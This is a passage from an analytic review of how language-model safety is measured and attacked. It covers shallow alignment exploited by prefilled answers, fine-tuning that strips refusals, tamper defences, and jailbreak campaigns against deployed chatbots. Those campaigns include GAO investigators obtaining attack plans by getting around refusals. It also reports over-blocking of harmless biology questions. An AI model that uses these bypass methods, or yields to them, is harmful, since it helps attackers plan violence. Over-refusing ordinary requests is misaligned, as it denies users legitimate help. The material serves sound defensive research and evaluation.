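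D(k) = Σᵥ π_aligned(v | x, y₍<k₎) · log[π_aligned(v | x, y₍<k₎) / π_base(v | x, y₍<k₎)]

Here x is the request, y₍<k₎ is the part of the harmful answer before position k, and v runs over every token the model could write next. This is the same Kullback–Leibler divergence that the RLHF objective penalises, computed separately at each position.

For both models, D(k) was high over the first few tokens and much lower after that, so alignment had mainly changed how the models began their answers. The aligned Llama 2 began 96.1% of its answers to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". This opening alone accounts for much of the safety. The base Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made it start with "I apologize, but I cannot". Even a model without safety training usually continues a refusal it has started, because texts that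 open with a refusal usually continue that way.

A model whose safety training mainly affects how it begins an answer can do well in ordinary tests and still be fragile. Suppose a base model starts a harmful answer with probability 0.5 and finishes one it has started with probability 0.9. Training that cuts the probability of starting to 0.001 but doesn't change the probability of finishing reduces the chance of a complete harmful answer from 45% to 0.09%. If anything gets the model past the opening, the chance is still 90%. In Qi and colleagues' tests, the aligned Llama 2 gave a harmful answer in 42.1% of cases when its response already began with five tokens of one, and in 57.0% when it began with 40.

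They attribute the problem to what the model sees in training. People who write example answers for training don't write half of a harmful reply and then refuse. RLHF scores answers that the model wrote itself, so a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces harmful openings from which it could learn to recover.

To remedy this, the researchers built 256 of the missing examples, each with a harmful request and a refusal. Half the time an example was drawn for training, they put the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful. Meta had not published its alignment process, so the researchers could only add this training to the finished Llama 2, not redo the alignment from scratch.

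| Attack on Llama 2 7B | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer already under way, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful answer already under way, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised prompts, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised prompts, second set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed sampling settings, first set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Changed sampling settings, second set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

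The retrained model also differed from the base model much further into harmful answers. Its win rate against an older model on ordinary instructions fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. But optimised prompts still worked almost one time in five, and the low rates in the first two rows were measured on openings of a length that the new training had covered.

### What later work confirmed and revised

Two later papers explain the pattern by how training works. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes it to a training signal that is stronger for early tokens than for late ones. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, for two common training methods, that updates mainly change the early tokens if the base model tends to continue a text the way it began. Such a model already tends to continue a refusal once it has started,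 so it has little to learn from the later tokens.

Newer models still have this weakness. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) covers 50 models from six providers, including recent reasoning models, and reports that prefill attacks drew harmful answers from every model, often with success rates above 95%. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current alignment as shallow. Its training method has the model assess a request before deciding whether to answer, which spreads the difference between the aligned and unaligned models across the whole assessment.

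The 2024 account needs some revision, because a shallowly aligned model may still carry internal signs that its answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that these signals persist deep into a reply and strengthen as it goes on. They are faint in the tokens the model is writing but become clear when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the model's turn. Alignment training seems to have left this information in the model without making the model act on it late in an answer.

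The depth of alignment is also a matter of degree. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much less likely each token of an unsafe answer is under an aligned model than under its unaligned counterpart. Between positions 20 and 100, the average difference in log-probability was 3.3 with the baseline training and 9.0 with a new training order. If those are natural logarithms, a typical token was about 27 times less likely with the baseline and about 8,100 times less likely with the new order. The baseline training therefore had some effect well beyond the start of the answer.

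Deeper training also helps some models much more than others. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a different remedy cut the average success rate of attacks that write the start of the model's answer from 49.6% to 21.7% across five models, but the attacks still succeeded against Llama 3 8B at least 83.5% of the time.

### When someone keeps training the model

Later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, brief fine-tuning on harmful examples raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. Corrupted feedback or training data can introduce unwanted behaviour, and even honest users' ratings contributed to the sycophancy (excessive flattery) of OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025. In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that some unwanted behaviour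 they had deliberately trained into test models survived safety training.

A common explanation for the erosion is that safety fine-tuning is often a "wrapper" around capabilities that remain intact, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings. Defenders can keep dangerous knowledge out of the model or make the wrapper harder to remove.

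### Leaving dangerous material out

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues ran the most thorough public test of filtering training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text on biology that could help someone build a weapon. A blocklist flagged documents that contained at least two suspicious terms. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training collection. In the final phase of training, a milder filter used a classifier to check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

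The researchers tested what the models had learned with a public multiple-choice test of related but harmless knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this test, so they dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also ran a harder version that scored each answer separately, without showing the model the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models then withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of the material that had been filtered out, more than ten times as much retraining as defences added after training withstood.

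That is not much retraining in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands, and they expect getting good data to be harder. The public test and its accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using a dangerous text that someone gives it or that it finds with a search tool. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this, but no combination O'Brien and colleagues tried worked when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the text. Filtering out toxic writing has worked less well in other studies. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because filtering suits precise knowledge found in few documents, and a model needs no special facts to be abusive.

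*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. The method worked better on larger models and was ten times more robust to hostile fine-tuning than a leading technique for making a trained model forget. The largest of these models had only 1.8 billion parameters, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026).

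The Chinese company Moonshot has since tried filtering on a model with nearly three trillion parameters. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained on unfiltered data solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. The previous model, K3, solved 33.3%. Filtering thus doubled the share of unsolved tasks, but the released model was still far better at hacking than K3.

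Timing may explain part of the difference from the biology results. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed the security data from two later stages of training and that the new model builds on K3. Any hacking knowledge K3 had already learned would have remained. *DETER* (2026), which proposes a newer defence, cites evidence that filtering suppresses a capability less when it starts late. Hacking is also harder to separate from useful skills, and Moonshot kept the general coding tasks.

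Outsiders can test the released weights but not the unfiltered version, so they cannot check the 9.5-point drop. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested the released model, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one.

### Training against tampering

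Other defenders accept that the model has dangerous knowledge and try to make its refusals survive retraining. TAR simulates attacks during training and rewards the model for still refusing afterwards. SEAM links harmful and harmless skills so that retraining for harm damages the whole model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, bypassed both without retraining, raising attack success rates from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

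In *TamperBench*, the broadest recent test, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had built-in defences. For the main attacks, they searched over 40 configurations per model and counted only those that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test by at most 10%, because a model that has lost its abilities is of little use to an attacker. They scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1, and the worst case was above 0.74 for every model. Even fine-tuning on harmless data raised the harmfulness scores.

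TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12, but even before any attack, the defended model scored only about 0.18 on the general test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended one. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves, across three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Against a much weaker attack, a carefully tuned defence cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model but only to 0.41 on another. Against full-strength attacks, neither of the two defences they tuned this way kept harmfulness below 0.82.

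Developers of such defences tend to report better results than the people who attack them. Hossain and colleagues cite a review in which developers often claimed their defences resisted thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers found that the best methods resisted several hundred. The figure of 10,000 steps for data filtering also comes from the developers, and *TamperBench* did not test filtering. *DETER* notes that stronger fine-tuning has substantially reduced the durability reported for earlier defences, so it tunes its attacks before measuring.

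### What carries over to closed models

Closed models differ from most of these models in size, training recipe and the filters around them. Size alone probably doesn't protect them. Hossain and colleagues ran a smaller set of attacks on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, and these models scored about as badly as related 8-billion-parameter models. The explanations for shallow alignment also concern training methods more than size, so if a provider uses those methods without correction, its models likely have some of the same weakness. But a provider may have corrected it, and the effects of published remedies vary so much between models that results on Llama are a poor guide to how well a correction worked on Claude or GPT-6 Astra.

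Fine-tuning also erodes safety training when a provider lets customers retrain a copy of its model. The provider can inspect the customers' training data first, and *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock did this but Google's Vertex AI did not. The provider can also restrict the training itself. Qi and colleagues tested a rule that limits how much fine-tuning can change the first five tokens of an answer. After training on harmful examples, Llama 2 gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time with the rule and 88.9% without it. After training on a harmless task, summarising conversations, the rates were 3.2% and 23.4%, and the summaries were nearly as good with the rule as without it. Someone with their own copy of the weights could train the model without the rule.

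A closed provider's filters may also catch what the model lets through, so testing the model alone can overstate the help a user would get. TechInformed reports that testers in an official comparison of Kimi K3 with US closed models ran the closed models without the system-level safeguards that are on in the public versions. Few outsiders get to test closed models with those safeguards off.

Outsiders cannot run most of these experiments. Qi and colleagues' measurement requires the base model and its probabilities for every possible next token, but an API usually returns only text, or at most probabilities for a few likely tokens. Tamper tests require the weights, and a filtering experiment requires the training data and enough money to train a second model. O'Brien and colleagues found that, as of August 2025, several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but none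 had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked. If a closed model fails to answer a dangerous biology question, an outsider has no reliable way to tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is refusing to share it.

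## Adversarial tests of deployed systems

Outsiders can't inspect the internals of a closed model, but they can attack the deployed product. A message sent to a public chatbot or API is subject to every safety layer the provider has enabled, so these tests are closer to what a real attacker faces than experiments on open weights are. Their results depend heavily on how hard testers try and what they count as a success. The results also become outdated quickly because providers now replace their models every few months.

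### Covert tests by the US government

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested the four most used chatbots: Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in November, describes two scenarios: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. Investigators randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario. All four produced a plan that GAO judged workable, each in less than 12 hours.

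Every chatbot at some point refused, removed information or suspended the account, but the investigators got around these safeguards each time with techniques already in common use. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The plans contained some mistakes. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, mentions misplaced roads in one case and, in another, an obstacle at the site that would have made the attack harder.

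According to the summary page of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the chatbots put together existing information within hours instead of weeks or months. Properly measuring the time saved would require a comparison group doing the same task without a chatbot.

ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators ran the experiment once per chatbot, so the sample is very small. One success in one test is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as low as 5%. If all four chatbots had the same rate, four successes out of four would rule out only rates below about 47%, because 0.47⁴ is roughly 0.05. These rates are per investigation, which can include many attempts, so they don't show how often a single message would work.

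GAO labelled the chatbots A to D and did not disclose which was which, so readers can't tell whose safeguards were easiest to bypass. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify the findings. Google pointed out that the tests used earlier models. ABC News reports that all four companies told GAO they had since improved their models and safeguards.

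Secrecy did have one advantage, because the providers couldn't prepare for the tests or treat the testers better than other users, as Meta reportedly did with the Japanese regulators' searches. The tests are therefore good evidence that a persistent person could get this kind of help from all four products in spring 2026, but they don't reliably show how the products compare.

### Fifteen hundred attacks on each model

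FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has run larger public tests. The first, in May 2026, shows why a test of safeguards has to include attacks. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) sent harmful requests to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, through its developer's API. The model refused every direct request. Under three kinds of attack, it complied with 98 to 100% of requests in every domain and kept nearly all of its normal ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

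The attacks took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of work. The quickest was a jailbreak posted on social media for DeepSeek's previous model, and it worked unchanged on the new one. DeepSeek can still add filters to its own service, but it can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

FAR.AI then used the jailbroken DeepSeek model to write test requests for a comparison of closed models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and built software that combines them into more than 100 million possible attacks. They drew 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer built another 500 from techniques that tend to work.

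The test used 72 requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half asked for technical details that have little legitimate use, without stating a purpose, and half were openly harmful. Outside experts reviewed the technical half. They agreed less about the chemistry and explosives requests, some of which might have an innocent reading.

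Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues tested attacks in three stages. An attack first had to succeed on 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones. The researchers tested attacks that passed both stages on all 72 requests, and called an attack universal for that model and domain if it worked on at least 75% (54 requests). The table counts attacks that were universal in at least one domain.

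| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference where there was a weakness to exploit. Against Grok, 77% of expert-guided attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of random ones. Against Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The expert mostly exploited the same weak points more effectively, since the success rates of the two sets of attacks were almost perfectly correlated across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains.

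The previous Claude and GPT models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had no universal jailbreaks either. Ten expert-guided attacks were universal in biology against Grok 4.3 and none were against Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more so. A new release can therefore become more vulnerable in one domain while it improves in another, and an average over domains would hide this.

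Timm and colleagues first screened Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that resisted the attacks, at a medium level of reasoning and ran the other two at a high level. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak because it gives the model more opportunity to detect that something is wrong, so these settings did not favour Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Putting a price on a jailbreak

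The dollar figures come from a model of an attacker who works through the random attacks one at a time. The attacker tries each on 8 requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, and tests the survivors on about 100 requests to confirm that they are reliable. Roughly,

cost ≈ price per attempt × attacks tried before one works × attempts per attack

Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, one attack in 50 is universal, and 5% of attacks pass a first screen of 8 attempts. Confirming an attack that passes takes 95 more attempts, for a total of 103, so the average attack uses 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts. Testing 50 attacks then costs about $64. Timm and colleagues also raise the estimate when the successful attacks are close copies of one another, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find than ten separate ideas.

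The models ranked the same under every assumption the researchers tried, but the estimated costs changed. An attacker who skips the first screen would pay $954 instead of $206 to find a universal cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and $6,200 instead of $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the Grok cyber figure at $24. All of these estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. The formula also omits one safety layer, since it doesn't account for a provider banning accounts during the search.

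The comparison matters because someone refused by one chatbot can try another. If two products can give the same dangerous help, the effort needed to get it depends largely on how hard it is to jailbreak the weaker one, however well the other is defended.

### How the judging affects the count

There were several hundred thousand answers, too many for people to read, so three automated evaluators scored them for compliance, relevance and harmful detail. An answer had to pass all three to count as a successful attack. FAR.AI staff checked the evaluators' combined results against 600 answers that the staff had labelled by hand. After reviewing the disagreements, they found that the evaluators had counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

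Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted jailbreaks. They could have missed a larger share of universal jailbreaks than the judge's error rate suggests, because an attack needs a high score to count as universal. If the judge missed 23.6% of successes at random, an attack that worked on every request would score only about 76%, barely enough to count. In biology the judge missed a third of the successes, so the same attack would score 67% and not count as universal.

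That may partly explain why none of the random attacks was a universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. But the judge's mistakes probably weren't random, because a borderline answer is easier to miss than a complete set of instructions. The ten biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 also show that an attack could pass.

The staff also labelled 100 randomly chosen answers from each of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after review, found no successful jailbreaks. Missed successes are therefore less likely to explain the zeros for Claude and GPT.

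FAR.AI did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. Earlier research had found that jailbroken models give worse answers, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this drop in quality disappears as models become more capable, and the DeepSeek test suggests the same. GAO's investigators were able to check accuracy much more closely because they had only four plans to examine.

### What zero successes mean

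Suppose a company tests an AI agent in 72 independent scenarios and no attack succeeds. If attacks work in a share p of such scenarios, the chance of no successes is (1 − p)⁷². That chance falls to 5% when p is about 4.1%, so the test rules out only success rates above roughly 4%, at 95% confidence. For n trials with no successes, this limit is approximately 3/n.

Ten runs of the same scenario are not independent, so running each of the 72 scenarios ten times does not justify the limit of about 0.4% that the approximation gives for 720 results. If the agent always fails in 4% of scenarios and never in the others, the repeats add no information about untested scenarios. They help only with failures that occur by chance, such as when a model refuses a request nine times and complies the tenth.

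A similar calculation applies to FAR.AI's findings of zero universal jailbreaks. If none of 1,000 randomly drawn attacks is universal, up to 0.3% of the pool could still be. An attacker would need only one universal jailbreak, and a pool of 100 million attacks could contain up to 300,000, even if the judging was perfect.

The figure of over $14,000 rests on the same reasoning. The cost formula divides by the number of successes, which is impossible when there are none, so Timm and colleagues use about three, the largest number compatible with finding none. This gives a lower limit on the cost of a random search. That limit would rise if FAR.AI tested more attacks and still found nothing. The estimate is $14,200 for every model and domain without a success, including biology for Grok, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to jailbreak.

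More importantly, these statistical limits hold only for attacks drawn from the same pool, so they don't cover adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's answers. FAR.AI left those out because they were too expensive to run on this scale. According to Timm and colleagues, adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. A skilled attacker who has failed with every known technique would move on to them.

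### Success per attempt, and the price of refusing

Gray Swan, an AI security company, counts individual successes instead of reusable ones. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives each model's chance of a "break" within one attempt, using jailbreaks of one or several messages that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. The results for three models released or tested in November 2026 were:

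| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Even the lowest of these rates adds up over many attempts. At 1.4% per attempt, someone who makes 50 independent attempts has a 51% chance of at least one success, and at 2.9% the chance is 77%. In practice, one person's attempts tend to fail for the same reason, which lowers these chances. A provider lowers them further if it bans the account after, say, ten attempts. But attackers also learn from their failures, which raises their chances.

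Gray Swan also runs public competitions with cash prizes, in which participants attack models without knowing which ones they are. These attacks can be adaptive, unlike FAR.AI's. In the November 2026 competition, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks, a rate of 2.8% per message. Rates ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Only about a quarter of the participants (1,179) broke any model, and those who did averaged 133 breaks each. The average break rate per message therefore overstates the danger from a typical participant and understates what a talented one can do.

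A safeguard could score perfectly on all these tests by blocking everything, so Fable 5's results need some caution. FAR.AI tested the model in mid-July, before Anthropic relaxed the biology filter that had blocked almost every biology question at launch. Part of the model's robustness in biology may have come from blocking harmless questions, which the leaderboard does not count.

In December 2026, the model-testing company Artificial Analysis introduced an index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, giving more weight to the refusals (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). Four of the index's five components are public tests, and the fifth adds common adversarial techniques.

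The index currently covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. Wrong answers are therefore easier to identify, but the index omits much of the dual-use work, such as searching for security flaws, where most of Fable 5's safety margin lies. A filter could score well on the index and still frustrate security professionals daily.

### Why GAO and FAR.AI got different results

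GAO obtained attack plans from both Claude and ChatGPT in spring 2026. A few months later, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for two generations of models from the same companies, which is compatible with GAO's result.

The tests partly concern different harms. FAR.AI's five domains include explosives but not physical attacks on the electrical grid. The results are anonymous, so Claude and ChatGPT might both have been in the grid scenario, but the chance of that is only one in six if every assignment was equally likely. Most likely, at least one of them gave help with a bombing, so the choice of scenario probably isn't the whole explanation.

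The definitions of success differ much more. GAO needed one plan from each chatbot, while FAR.AI was looking for a single attack that would work on most of a domain's requests. An attack that works on 20% of those requests has only about a 6% chance of passing the first stage of FAR.AI's test, and practically no chance of counting as universal. But an investigator who tries ten such attacks on a single request has an 89% chance of getting an answer, if the results are independent.

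The investigators also had hours to try something else after a refusal, while FAR.AI's attacks followed a fixed script with at most a prepared follow-up message. Mascaro reports that one chatbot at first refused to give details about the bomb, but gave them after the investigators found a way around its guardrails.

Finally, many pieces of information in an attack plan are harmless on their own, such as the date of a public event or the layout of a city. FAR.AI chose technical requests that would be hard to pass off as innocent, and a filter trained on weapons topics should recognise those best. A planner can disguise the purpose of most other questions. Anthropic's reply to GAO about misrepresented purposes fits this explanation, as does Glukhov and colleagues' argument that a filter can't catch a forbidden task if each piece of it looks acceptable.

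The dates probably matter less. Providers improved their safeguards between spring and July, but FAR.AI also recorded zeros for the older Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. GAO has not disclosed which model versions it tested, so outsiders cannot settle the question by repeating its attacks on the same versions.

### Which layer failed

When a jailbreak succeeds, every layer that could have stopped the answer has failed, and only later monitoring might still catch the user. A refusal is less informative because one working layer is enough to produce it, and the others might have failed unnoticed.

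Suppose a model refuses 90% of attacks and a filter catches 99% of the harmful answers that remain. Then one attack in a thousand succeeds. A model that refuses 99.9% of attacks and has no filter gives the same result, so an outsider who only counts successes can't tell the two systems apart. But if the first provider switches off its filter for a trusted customer, or an employee does so by mistake, the success rate rises from 0.1% to 10%, a risk the second system doesn't have.

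FAR.AI's leaderboard has this limitation because it measures each provider's system as a whole. Timm and colleagues attribute the strong results to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. These filters check the model's inputs and outputs, and a 2026 version also uses probes that read the model's internal activity. OpenAI deployed several layers of protection with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025.

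Filters are a plausible explanation for the good results, but the evidence comes from only two companies that had invested in them. Those companies may also have trained their models better, and the leaderboard has no results for Claude or GPT with the filters off.

The tests narrow down what went wrong with Grok and Gemini. When Timm and colleagues gave the models the chemistry and explosives requests without a jailbreak, every model refused nearly all of them and, when asked, classified nearly all of them as harmful. Under attack, Grok and Gemini either no longer detected the harm or answered despite detecting it, and no output filter blocked their answers.

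The form of a refusal sometimes suggests which safety layer acted. Text that disappears halfway through an answer suggests an output filter, and a suspended account suggests monitoring. GAO saw refusals, removed information and suspensions, but its table of results combines the three in one row, so readers can't tell which chatbot did what. Anthropic's API also labels the source of a refusal, and Artificial Analysis treats refusals by the API and by the model as different outcomes. But a dishonest provider could falsify such labels.

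Testing a model with and without its safety layers gives stronger evidence of what those layers do than testing the deployed system alone. For an open-weight model, a tester can run the weights without filters and send the same attacks to the developer's own service. If the model versions and settings match, any difference in the results comes from the layers around the model. Artificial Analysis tests open-weight models locally without safety classifiers and closed models through their makers' services. This reflects the conditions an attacker would face, but a gap between the two groups may come from the filters rather than the models.

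For a closed model, the comparison usually needs the provider's help. A tester vetted by Anthropic could send the same attacks to Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which differ only in their safeguards, and measure what the extra safeguards add. OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute live classifier labels, which are more direct because they show whether the classifier caught each attack.

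## Measurements of deployed systems in ordinary use

Most people who use a chatbot aren't trying to get past its safeguards, but the safety layers still affect the answers they get. Researchers therefore also send ordinary questions in bulk and compare the answers across products, languages and dates. This method shows how the systems respond to users, but it is much weaker at identifying the cause, because a refusal or a vague answer can look the same whichever layer produced it.

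### Requests with obvious warning signs

In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), an advocacy group, and CNN tested how ten popular chatbots respond to users who seem to be planning violence. Cueto's *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks* reports that they ran 18 scenarios and analysed 720 responses. An even split would be 72 responses per chatbot, or four per chatbot for each scenario. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the testers posed as 13-year-old boys.

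GAO's investigators worked around refusals, while the CCDH testers gave the chatbots reasons to refuse. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the CCDH prompts contained clues such as racist remarks and antisemitic ideas.

CCDH judged separately whether each response gave actionable help and whether it discouraged the user. About 75% of responses gave actionable help, including 100% of Perplexity's and 97% of Meta AI's. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time. Claude was the only chatbot that consistently discouraged the user, doing so in 76% of its responses.

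Whether a response counts as help is partly a matter of judgement, so stricter or looser judges could change the 75% figure considerably. A building's floor plan is useful to an attacker, but almost everyone else who asks for one would use it harmlessly. A test like this therefore largely measures whether a chatbot connects a request to the warning signs around it.

Gizmodo called the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour. For example, four responses to the same scenario are not independent tests. If all 72 of Perplexity's responses were independent, a perfect score would rule out a true rate below about 96%, at 95% confidence. If only the 18 scenarios count as independent, that limit drops to about 85%. The gap between Perplexity and Claude is large enough to remain after this correction, but small differences between chatbots might not. Several of the companies have also said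 they changed their products after the tests.

### One model, several products

A company may offer the same model on a website, in an app and through an API, with different safety layers in each. This became a point of dispute just before the US midterm elections of November 2026, when McQue (2026) reported for NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

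The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of seven chatbots and AI search tools. The researchers used questions that Google's autocomplete suggests to people searching for election information. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The error rate on these questions was about a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT.

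Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that IFPG had done part of the research through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. It also reports IFPG's answer that it had compared Claude's API and web responses internally and found them comparable.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible because several relevant layers are part of the product, not the model. Anthropic had recently updated the default instructions on its chat site to improve Claude's responses to people who want voting advice, whereas developers who use the API write their own instructions. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a feed of official voting information that the company built into ChatGPT. In Anthropic's own tests, two of its models searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions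 about the midterms, but developers have to switch web search on.

IFPG's comparison is the right kind of test, but its value depends on how many answers it covered. If it had covered 100 answers from each source and a third were wrong, the margin of error on the difference would be about 13 percentage points. The website's extra layers could then have cut errors from 33% to 25% without the comparison reliably showing it.

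Error rates also depend on what the judges count. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), another test of election answers, found problems in 29% of responses to general questions in English. More than half of the flawed responses were incomplete or unclear. Outdated or inaccurate responses made up 12% of the total, close to IFPG's 13.9%. ISD treated all of that 12% as potentially misleading, whereas IFPG applied a narrower standard and arrived at 5.9%.

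NPR also ran its own test of five chatbots, using three invented New York voters. All five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates. After two or three prompts, all except Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative voter, but none gave one to the independent voter. OpenAI objected that the test was designed to provoke a particular response and did not represent normal use. Anthropic said requests for advice on who or what to vote for appeared in about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in one week of September.

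A study of financial questions gives clearer evidence that a model's refusals can depend on the route used to access it. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions as "high risk" when the researchers used the API of its maker, Moonshot. When they sent identical requests through another company's service, which passed them to the same Moonshot system, the model answered all 20. The difference must therefore come from the route or from chance, and chance is unlikely to explain 20 reversals out of 20.

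When Chinese models in this study refused, it was usually because the source text named a Chinese leader. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about a state-owned liquor company because its annual report quoted a speech by Xi Jinping. Such refusals were rare, with 18 remaining in 23,736 attempts.

### Testing the filter by itself

Some companies sell their moderation filters as separate services, so researchers can test a filter without going through a chatbot. In 2024, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to five of these services (*Lost in Moderation*, 2025). They used existing collections of text, with equal numbers of examples that people had labelled hateful and harmless.

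The table compares one collection of mostly explicit hate speech with one of implicit hate speech, which relies on stereotypes and insinuation.

| Service | Explicit: harmless texts flagged | Explicit: hateful texts missed | Implicit: harmless texts flagged | Implicit: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
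| Microsoft Azure | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9% | 53.4% |
| Perspective (Google's Jigsaw) | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55% |

Every service missed more of the implicit hate speech, probably because the filters rely heavily on words that name a group. To check this, Hartmann and colleagues took neutral sentences and changed only the group. Replacing a term for the majority group with "gay" raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a set of 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google's service flagged 385.

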